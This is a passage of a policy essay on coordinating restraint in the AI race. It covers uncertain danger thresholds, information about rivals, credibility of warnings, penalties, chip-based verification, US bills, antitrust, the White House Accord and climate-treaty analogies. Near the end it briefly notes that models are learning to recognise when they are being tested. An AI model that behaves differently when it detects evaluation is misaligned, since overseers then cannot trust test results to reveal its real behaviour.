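
The 2026 experiment also complicates the earlier findings. When the average threshold was 100, groups facing a wide range of possible thresholds contributed about as much as groups that knew the exact figure. Uncertainty reduced contributions only when the average was 150 and safety was expensive.

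### Whether AI has such a threshold

In the experiments, falling short of the threshold by even one chip meant certain disaster. AI may have no threshold this sharp. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, crossing the known safety threshold only exposes firms to a risk of disaster, so a developer could reasonably think that a short time above it is worth the risk.

Frontier safety policies contain thresholds too, but developers choose them. A model can cross one without causing harm, and its developer can then rewrite the threshold. How dangerous a model is also depends on its safeguards and who uses it, so no single measure of capability could identify the point where catastrophe begins.

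AI also differs from climate change in that a single developer might cross the line alone. This would make restraint easier if everyone knew exactly where the line was and that crossing it meant ruin, because no developer would want to cross it, whatever its rivals did. It makes restraint harder if the location is uncertain. Other countries can offset one country's excess emissions, but cautious developers can't undo what a reckless one has released.

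The limit of 15.8 chips comes from the experiment's payoffs, so it does not mean that AI developers can cooperate only if they know the danger point to within 10%. Because people are willing to act on vaguer knowledge when the stakes are greater, a loss of €30 instead of €15 would have raised the limit to about 31.6 chips, wide enough to include the ranges of 140 to 160 and 135 to 165.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger point is equally likely to be at any of the next *R* steps of progress, and that each step is worth $1 billion to a developer. If a disaster would cost the developer $500 billion, it gains by stopping now if *R* is below 500 and its rivals stop too. If limited liability caps its loss at $20 billion, *R* must be below 20. Scientists must therefore locate the danger more precisely when the developer would bear less of the damage.

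Even an uncertain threshold can encourage more cooperation than no threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) compared "dangerous" climate change, which has an uncertain threshold, with "gradual" change, which has none, and Hurlstone and colleagues report that players cooperated more in the dangerous case. Hurlstone and colleagues also point out that the best way to locate a tipping point may be to get closer to it, by which time it can be too late to stop. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that firm evidence about AI may arrive too late. It urges governments to start tracking AI hardware and monitoring chips now, so that they could restrain development later if they judged it necessary.

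### Knowing how capable rivals are

Facts about a rival's progress can push a race in either direction. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extend the 2013 race model to show when each happens. Two states compete to build a powerful military technology, and each sacrifices some performance for safety. In the 2013 model, the better performer always won. Here it only has better odds. A state whose performance is *k* beats a rival whose performance is *j* with probability

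1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k* − *j*))),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is low, luck matters a great deal. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three conditions as the 2013 model.

- Unknown: neither state knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each is as likely to be ahead as behind, and can't tell whether cutting corners would help it. This condition is never riskier than the private one.
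- Private: each state knows only its own capability. Strong states can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble, so the danger comes mainly from a weak state that wins.
- Public: both states know both capabilities. If they are far apart, they compete less. If they are close, both cut safety sharply, so the danger comes mainly from close races.

In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. When *m* is 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. As *m* falls, luck plays a larger part, so two states that know they are close in capability gain little by cutting corners and quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

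Better information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War offers an example of each. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would soon have hundreds, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles, against 40 of its own. Accurate public figures might have prevented the rush. In the space race, better information sped up the competition. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. After the Soviets launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, it sped up the programme and put a satellite into orbit four months later.

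These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the theory and because a satellite launch posed little danger to other countries.

States can also learn how decisive the race is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues connect this growing certainty to the rise in spending and the lower priority of safety. The American entry into the war must also have contributed a lot. Still, the case suggests that a convincing forecast of rapid AI progress could itself make a race more dangerous, even if it gave no information about which side was ahead.

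In this model, each state chooses once and can't respond to the other's choice. When rivals can respond, seeing each other's progress reassures them, which is why pacing is harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model when capabilities are hidden.

Yet even assurance can get worse before it gets better. Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Racing to Ruin*, reports this result for firms that would each stop if they knew the other had, and Clark (2026) highlights it in *Import AI 468*. Suppose the firms trust each other moderately.

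1. If news travels slowly, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped must keep racing for a long time, at growing risk. It may do better to stop immediately and hope that the rival follows.
2. If news travels faster, waiting is cheaper. Each firm now prefers to stop second, and the arrangement in which both stop early can fall apart.
3. If news travels fast enough, a firm gains too little from holding out, and stopping early becomes stable again.

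A modest improvement in monitoring could leave two rivals worse off. Nobody has measured how fast monitoring must be to help AI developers cooperate.

Rivals could also share their methods as well as their progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs passing through a dangerous "takeoff" period. In its illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much each devotes to research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab immediately published its findings about capabilities, the labs would slow to that coordinated pace even with no rule, because extra research would add to the danger without putting any lab ahead of the others.

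This depends heavily on all the labs publishing at once. A lab that published three months late would have a three-month lead, so the labs would need some way to enforce openness. Publication would also give the findings to people outside the race, some of whom might misuse them.

*The Closing Window* recommends a narrower exchange, in which the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. The aim is to build trust and help each side judge whether the other is close to building a dangerous system. But each side would also learn how close the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that this knowledge is risky if the two are nearly level and a small lead would decide the outcome, unless the exchange comes with an agreement to slow down.

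### Knowing who will win

People often find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour. The political scientist Oran Young applied this idea to environmental agreements, arguing that states behind a "veil of uncertainty" about their own future positions are more willing to accept arrangements that are fair to everyone. The economist Charles Kolstad later used formal models of such agreements to show that learning can make cooperation worse.

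In a hypothetical example, two countries can either race or sign a treaty that gives each a payoff of 0. If they race, the winner gains 60 and the loser loses 100.

- If each has an even chance of winning, each expects to lose 20 by racing, so both sign.
- If both learn for certain who would win, the future winner expects to gain 60 and refuses, although the two countries together would still lose 40.
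- Certainty isn't necessary. A country refuses as soon as it puts its own chance of winning above 62.5%.

Both countries understand the danger correctly, and their more accurate knowledge has turned an easy agreement into a conflict of interests. The losing country could still rescue the treaty by paying the winner between 60 and 100. The economists Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo similarly qualified the pessimistic view of learning. They found that learning does the most harm when it reveals how the benefits of an agreement will be distributed, and that payments between countries can offset the damage.

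Learning about a danger that both countries share helps them cooperate. If they discovered that accidents from racing would reduce each country's expected payoff by a further 70, even the certain winner would expect to lose 10 by racing and would sign without payment. In practice, a test result that shows a model is dangerous often also shows that its developer is ahead, so a single test can provide both kinds of information.

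*The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that no one yet knows who will win the AI race. It cites the shock that the Chinese developer DeepSeek caused in early 2025 as a sign that even current leaders can't count on staying ahead. It adds that spying and independent discovery may prevent any winner from keeping the technology to itself. If the outcome is still uncertain, governments have a reason to negotiate early, before one of them becomes confident of victory. They would also need penalties strong enough to hold the winner to the deal once the outcome is known. In the example, the penalty for breaking the treaty would have to be more than 60.

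But uncertainty about the winner leads to agreement only if both sides see the race as a bad gamble. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because China would not pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". A government that thinks this way may respond to doubt about winning by racing harder.

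### Warnings from a rival

An AI developer is often the first to see signs that its technology is dangerous, but its competitors have reason to doubt its warnings, because a false or exaggerated alarm could persuade them to slow down while the developer carries on. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines this problem using two competing labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

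The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap", in which the labs set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to trigger joint action. In physics, hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past as well as on current conditions.

Competition can raise the level of risk at which a lab will act. Suppose a safety project costs a lab 10 and would prevent a disaster that would cost it 100. Without a competitor, the lab should act once the risk is above 10%. If two such labs compete, and acting alone would also cost either one 40 in lost market position, each will wait until the risk is above 50%. Neither will then act on a warning that puts the risk at 30%, even if both believe it completely, though they would if they could agree to act together. Their inaction is a coordination failure, which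 an outsider might mistake for poor understanding of the warning.

The second result is about selective disclosure. Even without lying, a lab that picks its evidence to make a warning look more severe can destroy trust in the evidence that the labs share. Suppose a rival initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones.

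- If the lab ran one test and would have reported any result, an alarm should raise the rival's estimate from 10% to 67%.
- If the rival knows that the lab ran ten independent tests and would report only an alarming one, the same alarm should raise its estimate to just 22%. Ten tests on a safe model produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.
- If the rival can then run an equally good test of its own, and that test also gives an alarm, its estimate should rise from 22% to 83%.

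The last step agrees with the paper's conclusion that a warning is most credible when rivals can almost verify the evidence themselves. OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in worked partly because Anthropic could check its own records instead of deciding how far to trust OpenAI. OpenAI also wasn't asking for a slowdown, so Anthropic had less reason to suspect a trick.

Requests to slow down meet much more suspicion. Axios notes that the business of building AI has kept growing even though labs have warned for years that the technology could become extraordinarily dangerous. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, the heads of several other American AI companies soon supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on the subject. Yet Fudenberg and Koh report the criticism that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and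 their profits. The critics could be right about the motive even if the warning is accurate.

A large lead also makes a lab's warnings harder to verify. A lab far ahead of everyone else might discover a danger that no competitor has a model advanced enough to reproduce. The most important warning might then be the least likely to be believed. Labs that are nearly level can easily check each other's claims, but in a decisive race they are also under the most pressure to cut corners.

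### What kind of knowledge helps

The table brings together the conditions under which each kind of knowledge helps or harms cooperation.

| What the parties learn | When it helps | When it fails or harms |
|---|---|---|
| Where the danger begins | The location is precise enough for the size of the loss, and there is still time to act | The range stays wide, or the danger turns out to be closer than people thought and little time is left to act |
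| How bad a disaster would be | Each party would bear much of the loss and can still influence whether it happens | The loss falls on others, or each party thinks the race is unavoidable |
| How capable rivals are | Luck matters a great deal, the gap is wide, or the parties are checking an agreement | The rivals are close, a small lead decides the race, and no agreement restrains them |
| Whether a rival has stopped | News travels fast enough that holding out gains little | Trust is moderate and faster news mainly encourages each side to wait for the other |
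| How rivals build their systems | Every lab publishes at once, so none can gain a lead | Some labs delay, or the findings reach people who would misuse them |
| Who would win the race | The loser can compensate the winner, or a binding agreement is already in force | The parties are still negotiating and the likely winner prefers to race |
| That a rival has found a danger | The recipient can nearly verify the evidence itself | The sender selects the evidence, or each lab fears losing its position by acting alone |

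## Institutions for agreeing on restraint and enforcing it

If developers and governments already understand the danger, restraint depends on promises that their rivals can believe, not on more evidence. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, those promises must be enforced with penalties, while in a Stag Hunt they mainly require a way for each side to check that the other is complying.

### Penalties and assurance

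A penalty deters a party that weighs up its average gains and losses when

*q* × *F* > *G*,

where *q* is the chance that enforcers detect and punish cheating, *F* is what the punishment costs the cheater, and *G* is what the cheater gains.

In the two-firm Prisoner's Dilemma, a guaranteed penalty of $30 million outweighed the $20 million gain from releasing early. But if inspectors catch only half of all early releases, the expected penalty falls to $15 million, which is less than the gain. To deter early release, the penalty would then have to exceed $40 million, or $200 million if inspectors caught only one early release in ten.

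The fines that US lawmakers have proposed look small by this standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a rushed release, that a company could gain $10 billion by ignoring such an order. Three months at the top rate would cost it $1.8 billion. Even if the fine were certain, it would have to run for 500 days to cancel the gain. Governments have stronger tools than fines. An order that actually keeps a model off the market removes much of the gain, and the threat of prison applies to executives who would not pay a corporate fine themselves.

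Rivals can also punish each other by ending the agreement. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose one early release makes both firms release early in every later round. The cheater gains $20 million once, then loses $60 million a round. If each round has a chance δ of being followed by another, the expected loss is 60δ/(1 − δ) million dollars, which exceeds the gain when δ is above 1/4. Companies that release models every few months can easily meet this condition. But the threat fails if the cheater can win so decisively that there are no later rounds, which many people fear could happen with superintelligence. In that case, someone has to catch and stop the cheater before it wins, so the speed of detection matters as well as its probability.

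In the Stag Hunt, each firm should wait if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait. Suppose a firm puts the chance that its rival will wait at 40%, and inspectors then visit the rival. The inspectors catch 60% of firms that are secretly preparing a release and never accuse an innocent one. If they find nothing, the first firm should raise its estimate to 62.5%, which is enough for it to wait even without the threat of a penalty. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the same inspection would achieve nothing without a penalty of more than $33 million.

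### What inspectors can and cannot see

Most plans for verification start with computing power, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Several US proposals apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,000 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months.

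A data centre of that size is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, electricity companies know how much power it draws, and chip makers know how many chips they sold. But an inspector can't tell from any of this what the chips are doing, because a data centre training a forbidden model can look much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

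Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to look inside.

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is working on.
2. The chip's owner keeps a record of how it trained each model, detailed enough for inspectors to check that the saved copies came from a permitted training run.
3. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a secret stockpile.

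Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every chip. If a forbidden training run uses 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in the run. If the run uses 0.1%, the sample would need to be about 3,000. The calculation fails if owners can tamper with the chips' records or if some chips are missing from the inspectors' list.

The technology for verifying international AI agreements is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat all six, but engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the tools they require. Many employees of leading AI companies seem to agree that this work is needed.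 In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

Chip tracking is the most familiar part of the plan, and even that has gone badly. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major customer of the chip maker Nvidia, helped supply China with restricted chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he did not know of any diversion through Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia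 had shipped there. If the seller and its own government can't agree on where the chips went, a foreign inspector would find it even harder to trace them. Congress is considering several bills to tighten export controls, including the Chip Security Act, which thezvi lists among the measures that Amodei supports.

### Binding rules within one country

A national law is the simplest way to solve a coordination failure between companies, because it binds them all and none has to trust the others. Some American states have already passed laws on AI developers. Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, that New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws mostly require disclosure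 and leave companies free to decide how fast to develop AI.

Federal AI policy is mostly voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up government testing that developers can choose to join and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. That month, however, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

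By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for frontier models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main control | Limits on pace | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
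| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Evaluations and a power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | No direct limit | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before each advanced model's release | No direct limit | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards that a model must meet before internal or public use | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities or the inputs to development grow | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |

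The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that version "a visibility bill at heart", though it also included a strong emergency power. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that refused could face civil or criminal penalties. The bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

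Only the SAFE AI Act comes close to what the coordination diagnosis calls for. If every American developer faced the same limit on growth, none would fall behind the others by obeying it. The regulator could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. According to the sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Act would include civil penalties and emergency powers. But apart from the emergency powers, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, enough time for developers to release several more generations of models.

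None of the three is law. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the Democratic majorities taking over in January to push for frontier safety rules, but considers the rules' scope and timing uncertain while a Republican is president.

American law also can't bind Chinese developers. Whether restraint at home would give them the lead, as many people conclude, depends on how much of their progress comes from following American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, methods and leaks. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also wait longer to learn from it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues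 (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, likewise expect domestic pacing to slow China down, and see it as a possible first step towards an international agreement.

Most of the race models assume that a laggard keeps its speed when the leader slows down. If the laggard slows down too, the leader loses less by holding back and needs less assurance before doing so. The estimate is rough, however, and Chinese companies that could no longer follow might put more effort into their own research.

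### When companies agree among themselves

Without a law, companies could still agree on limits among themselves. In the United States, such an agreement could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, because a promise between competitors to improve their products more slowly closely resembles a cartel.

Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei, in his September essay on pacing, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without the government having to take part. The European Union could not easily grant one, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

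Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a law. The next day, another OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement. Their evidence is almost entirely public statements. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

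A sincere concern for safety may not protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they agree to restrain competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that a group can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies could try to distinguish their case, for instance by arguing that a joint safety standard makes their products better. That argument is easier to make for a shared safety test than for a shared limit on the pace of development.

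Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies judge which conversations the authorities will tolerate, but it would not stop consumers from suing. Congress has a narrower option in a bipartisan bill from July, which would let AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). That would help them learn from each other's incidents, but an agreement on pace would probably still carry the full legal risk.

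The experts have good reason to be cautious. A cartel that wants to save money on research could sign the same agreement as a group of frightened developers, and an official can tell them apart only by judging how large the danger is. A law that sets the limit avoids most of this problem, because each company can obey it without making an agreement with its competitors.

### The White House Accord

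The most prominent joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

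- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text allows that governments might later turn these steps into law, but it creates no legal obligation. Trump called it "morally binding".

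On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials that each would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

The Accord does not limit how fast or how far a company may develop its models, and it sets no penalties, so it does nothing to solve a Prisoner's Dilemma over speed. It could help in a Stag Hunt over safety practices, since a company might be happy to pay for careful monitoring if it knew that its rivals were doing the same. But the auditors report to each company's own board, so unless the companies share the results, a rival knows that an auditor exists but learns very little about what the auditor found.

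### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) welcomes, in a footnote, the White House's steps to establish an incident reporting hotline, citing a White House fact sheet about Xi Jinping's state visit in September. Axios also reported a bilateral dialogue in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A fact sheet is one government's written account of what it has agreed, so it is firmer than a remark to reporters but much weaker than a text that both sides have signed.

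After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account used the broader, more ambiguous phrase that AI should stay "always under human control".

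Neither the written nor the spoken commitments limit AI development. The hotline could still prevent a war, for example if an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had hours to decide whether Washington had ordered the intrusion. But it would not show either side how fast the other was building AI. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, had the same limitations, and the two governments did not sign their first agreements to limit strategic weapons until 1972.

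### Why states keep their promises

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how much enforcement a treaty needs. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observe that states keep most of their treaties most of the time. A government negotiates a treaty with its own interests in mind, so it usually wants to comply once it has signed. Chayes and Chayes attribute most failures to comply to ambiguous text, to governments lacking the money, skills or control over their own citizens to carry out what they promised, or to the time that changes take. They think governments seldom make a calculated decision to cheat. They therefore recommend openness, help with compliance and a way to settle disputes about meaning. They consider formal sanctions expensive, hard to organise and rarely useful.

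In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high and enforcement rare partly because states choose treaties that require little of them. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A country that promises only what it had already planned to do will comply without any threat. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, so the larger the punishment must be to deter it.

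A fine deters cheating only if its expected cost exceeds what the firm gains by cheating. Suppose a firm gains $3 million by breaking a one-month delay and $20 million by breaking a six-month delay. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a $10 million fine has an expected cost of $5 million, which is enough to deter a firm from breaking the one-month delay but not the six-month one. Someone who had seen only the shorter delay in operation might conclude that small fines work well.

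People disagree about AI in much the same way. Those who see a learning failure tend to expect, like Chayes and Chayes, that companies will mostly behave well once they have clear rules and good information. Google's dispute over its Deep Think upgrade gives this view some support, since it was about what counts as a material increase in performance. Those who see a coordination failure expect companies to break their promises when keeping them becomes burdensome. They can point to Anthropic, which kept its pledge to pause while it did not have to act on it, then dropped the pledge in February 2026, partly because of its competitors.

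Downs and his co-authors' measure also offers a way to judge the Accord in January. All six companies may well meet its deadlines, but much of what it requires may be shallow, since thezvi points out that the major developers already test their models before release and that it would be "insane" not to. A better sign of depth would be a company delaying a valuable model because its auditor objected.

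The two views are compatible on the need for clear terms. An agreement that relies on penalties needs them at least as much as one that relies on goodwill, because nobody can punish a violation if the rule is too vague to show who broke it. The views disagree about what happens when the terms are clear but a party could still gain a great deal by breaking them. *On Compliance* is less useful in that case, and a race to build superintelligence might be the most extreme example of it.

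### Agreeing on the wrong limit

The main weakness of all these institutions is that somebody has to choose a limit, possibly before anyone knows where the danger lies. Negotiators are then likely to limit whatever is easiest to count. In the 1972 SALT agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, which satellites could see. They did not limit warheads, and both countries went on to fit missiles with several warheads each.

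AI agreements could limit compute, much as arms control treaties limited missile launchers. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. It would then fall well below a legal threshold set near 10²⁶, so the law would not cover it. A limit could also stop large but harmless models, and companies that had seen this happen would have less respect for the next limit.

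Parties that disagree about the danger may also agree to only as much restraint as the least worried of them will accept. If three governments want delays of twelve months, six months and one month, and each has a veto, they will probably agree on one month and may then treat the matter as settled.

Anthropic faced this accusation in October 2026, when Politico revealed that it had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. The draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger rules later. Those thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe, but the bills differ in who can act. According to CNA, Anthropic's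 draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, though he too thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

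Supporters of early agreements reply that the parties can revise a limit once they know more, and that tightening an existing system of inspections and penalties is easier than building one in a crisis. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which at first required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Three years later, with stronger evidence, its members agreed to phase them out completely. The SAFE AI Act is similar in that it would leave the limits on growth to a regulator instead of writing them into the law.

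Enforcement can also make up for some ignorance about the danger, because a legal limit can be exact even when the point at which catastrophe occurs is uncertain. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game, the threshold for avoiding catastrophe lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. An expensive chip cost €1 and paid its buyer back only €0.05, plus a cut in the risk of catastrophe worth €0.15. If the group had agreed on a target and fined each player more than €0.95 for every chip missing from their share, buying those chips would have saved players money even without counting the lower risk. The players would still have to choose a target, and a low one would leave them at risk of catastrophe.

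Agreements are harder to revise when the parties are few and powerful. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote could tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered, and the change bound every member. In a two-party agreement, the United States and China could never outvote each other, so whichever side was ahead could block a stricter limit. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance that the limit will tighten if a model fails a particular test, which would be easier to accept while neither knows whose model will fail first. But they would have to agree now on which test to trust, and models are already learning to recognise when they are being tested.

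## Institutions for finding out about risks and revising rules

Anyone who sets a limit on AI today has to guess where the danger lies. If governance fails mainly because people don't know enough, the first limit matters less than how quickly someone can correct it and what evidence they use. The fullest case for correcting limits as evidence comes in is from climate policy.

### Bargaining before anyone knows what is possible

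*Making the Paris Process More Effective* (Sabel and Victor, 2016) tries to explain why 25 years of climate negotiations had achieved so little. It argues that governments can bargain directly when each knows its own interests and what it can deliver, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their nuclear weapons. In climate talks, nobody could predict which technologies would work or what deep cuts would cost. A government that doesn't know whether it can keep a promise, or how others will react if it can't, has good reason to promise little.

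Sabel and Victor recommend a cycle that they call experimentalist governance.

1. The parties agree that a problem is urgent and set a provisional goal, even if they agree on little else.
2. People who deal with the problem directly, such as firms and local regulators, try their own ways of reaching the goal.
3. In return for this freedom, they report their results, including their failures.
4. Their peers compare the results, spread what works and drop what doesn't.
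5. The parties tighten, relax or extend the goal, and the cycle starts again.

Their main example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In *Fixing the Climate* (Barbera and Sabel, 2023), an interview about a later book with Victor, Sabel says that when governments signed the treaty in 1987, scientists did not yet understand some of the main reactions that destroy ozone over the Antarctic, and experts thought industry could find substitutes for only about half of the harmful products. He disputes the common view that the treaty was easy because scientists already understood the problem and industry already had substitutes. The treaty's technical options committees, which included engineers from companies that used the chemicals, worked out what was feasible in one industry after another, and governments then adjusted the targets.

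Firms have a reason to withhold what they know, since a regulator that can't tell what is feasible can't demand much. Sabel's answer is a penalty default, a harsh rule that takes effect unless firms help design a better one. California's air regulator used this method to get cleaner cars. It threatened carmakers with demanding standards, phased in over several years, and offered to review the standards with them as evidence came in.

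Suppose a default rule would cost each of two AI developers $50 million. If only one helps design a replacement, the new rule suits its technology and costs it $10 million, but costs its rival $60 million. If both help, the new rule costs each of them $20 million.

- Without a threat, two silent developers pay nothing, so neither wants to speak first.
- If they see a 30% chance that the regulator will impose the default, joint silence costs each of them $15 million on average. Each now does better by talking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither talked. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma that benefits the public.
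- If they see more than a 40% chance, joint silence costs them more than joint cooperation, and even the two firms together are better off talking.

Silence stops being stable once the chance passes 20%. The regulator needs a threat that firms take seriously, but it doesn't need to know much about the technology.

### Whether Montreal worked by learning or by threat

The economist Scott Barrett, co-author of the climate threshold experiments, explains Montreal's success differently. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) points to the treaty's ban on trade between members and non-members in the harmful chemicals and in products containing them. The threat worked without members ever having to carry it out. Rich countries also paid poorer countries' costs of complying, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007.

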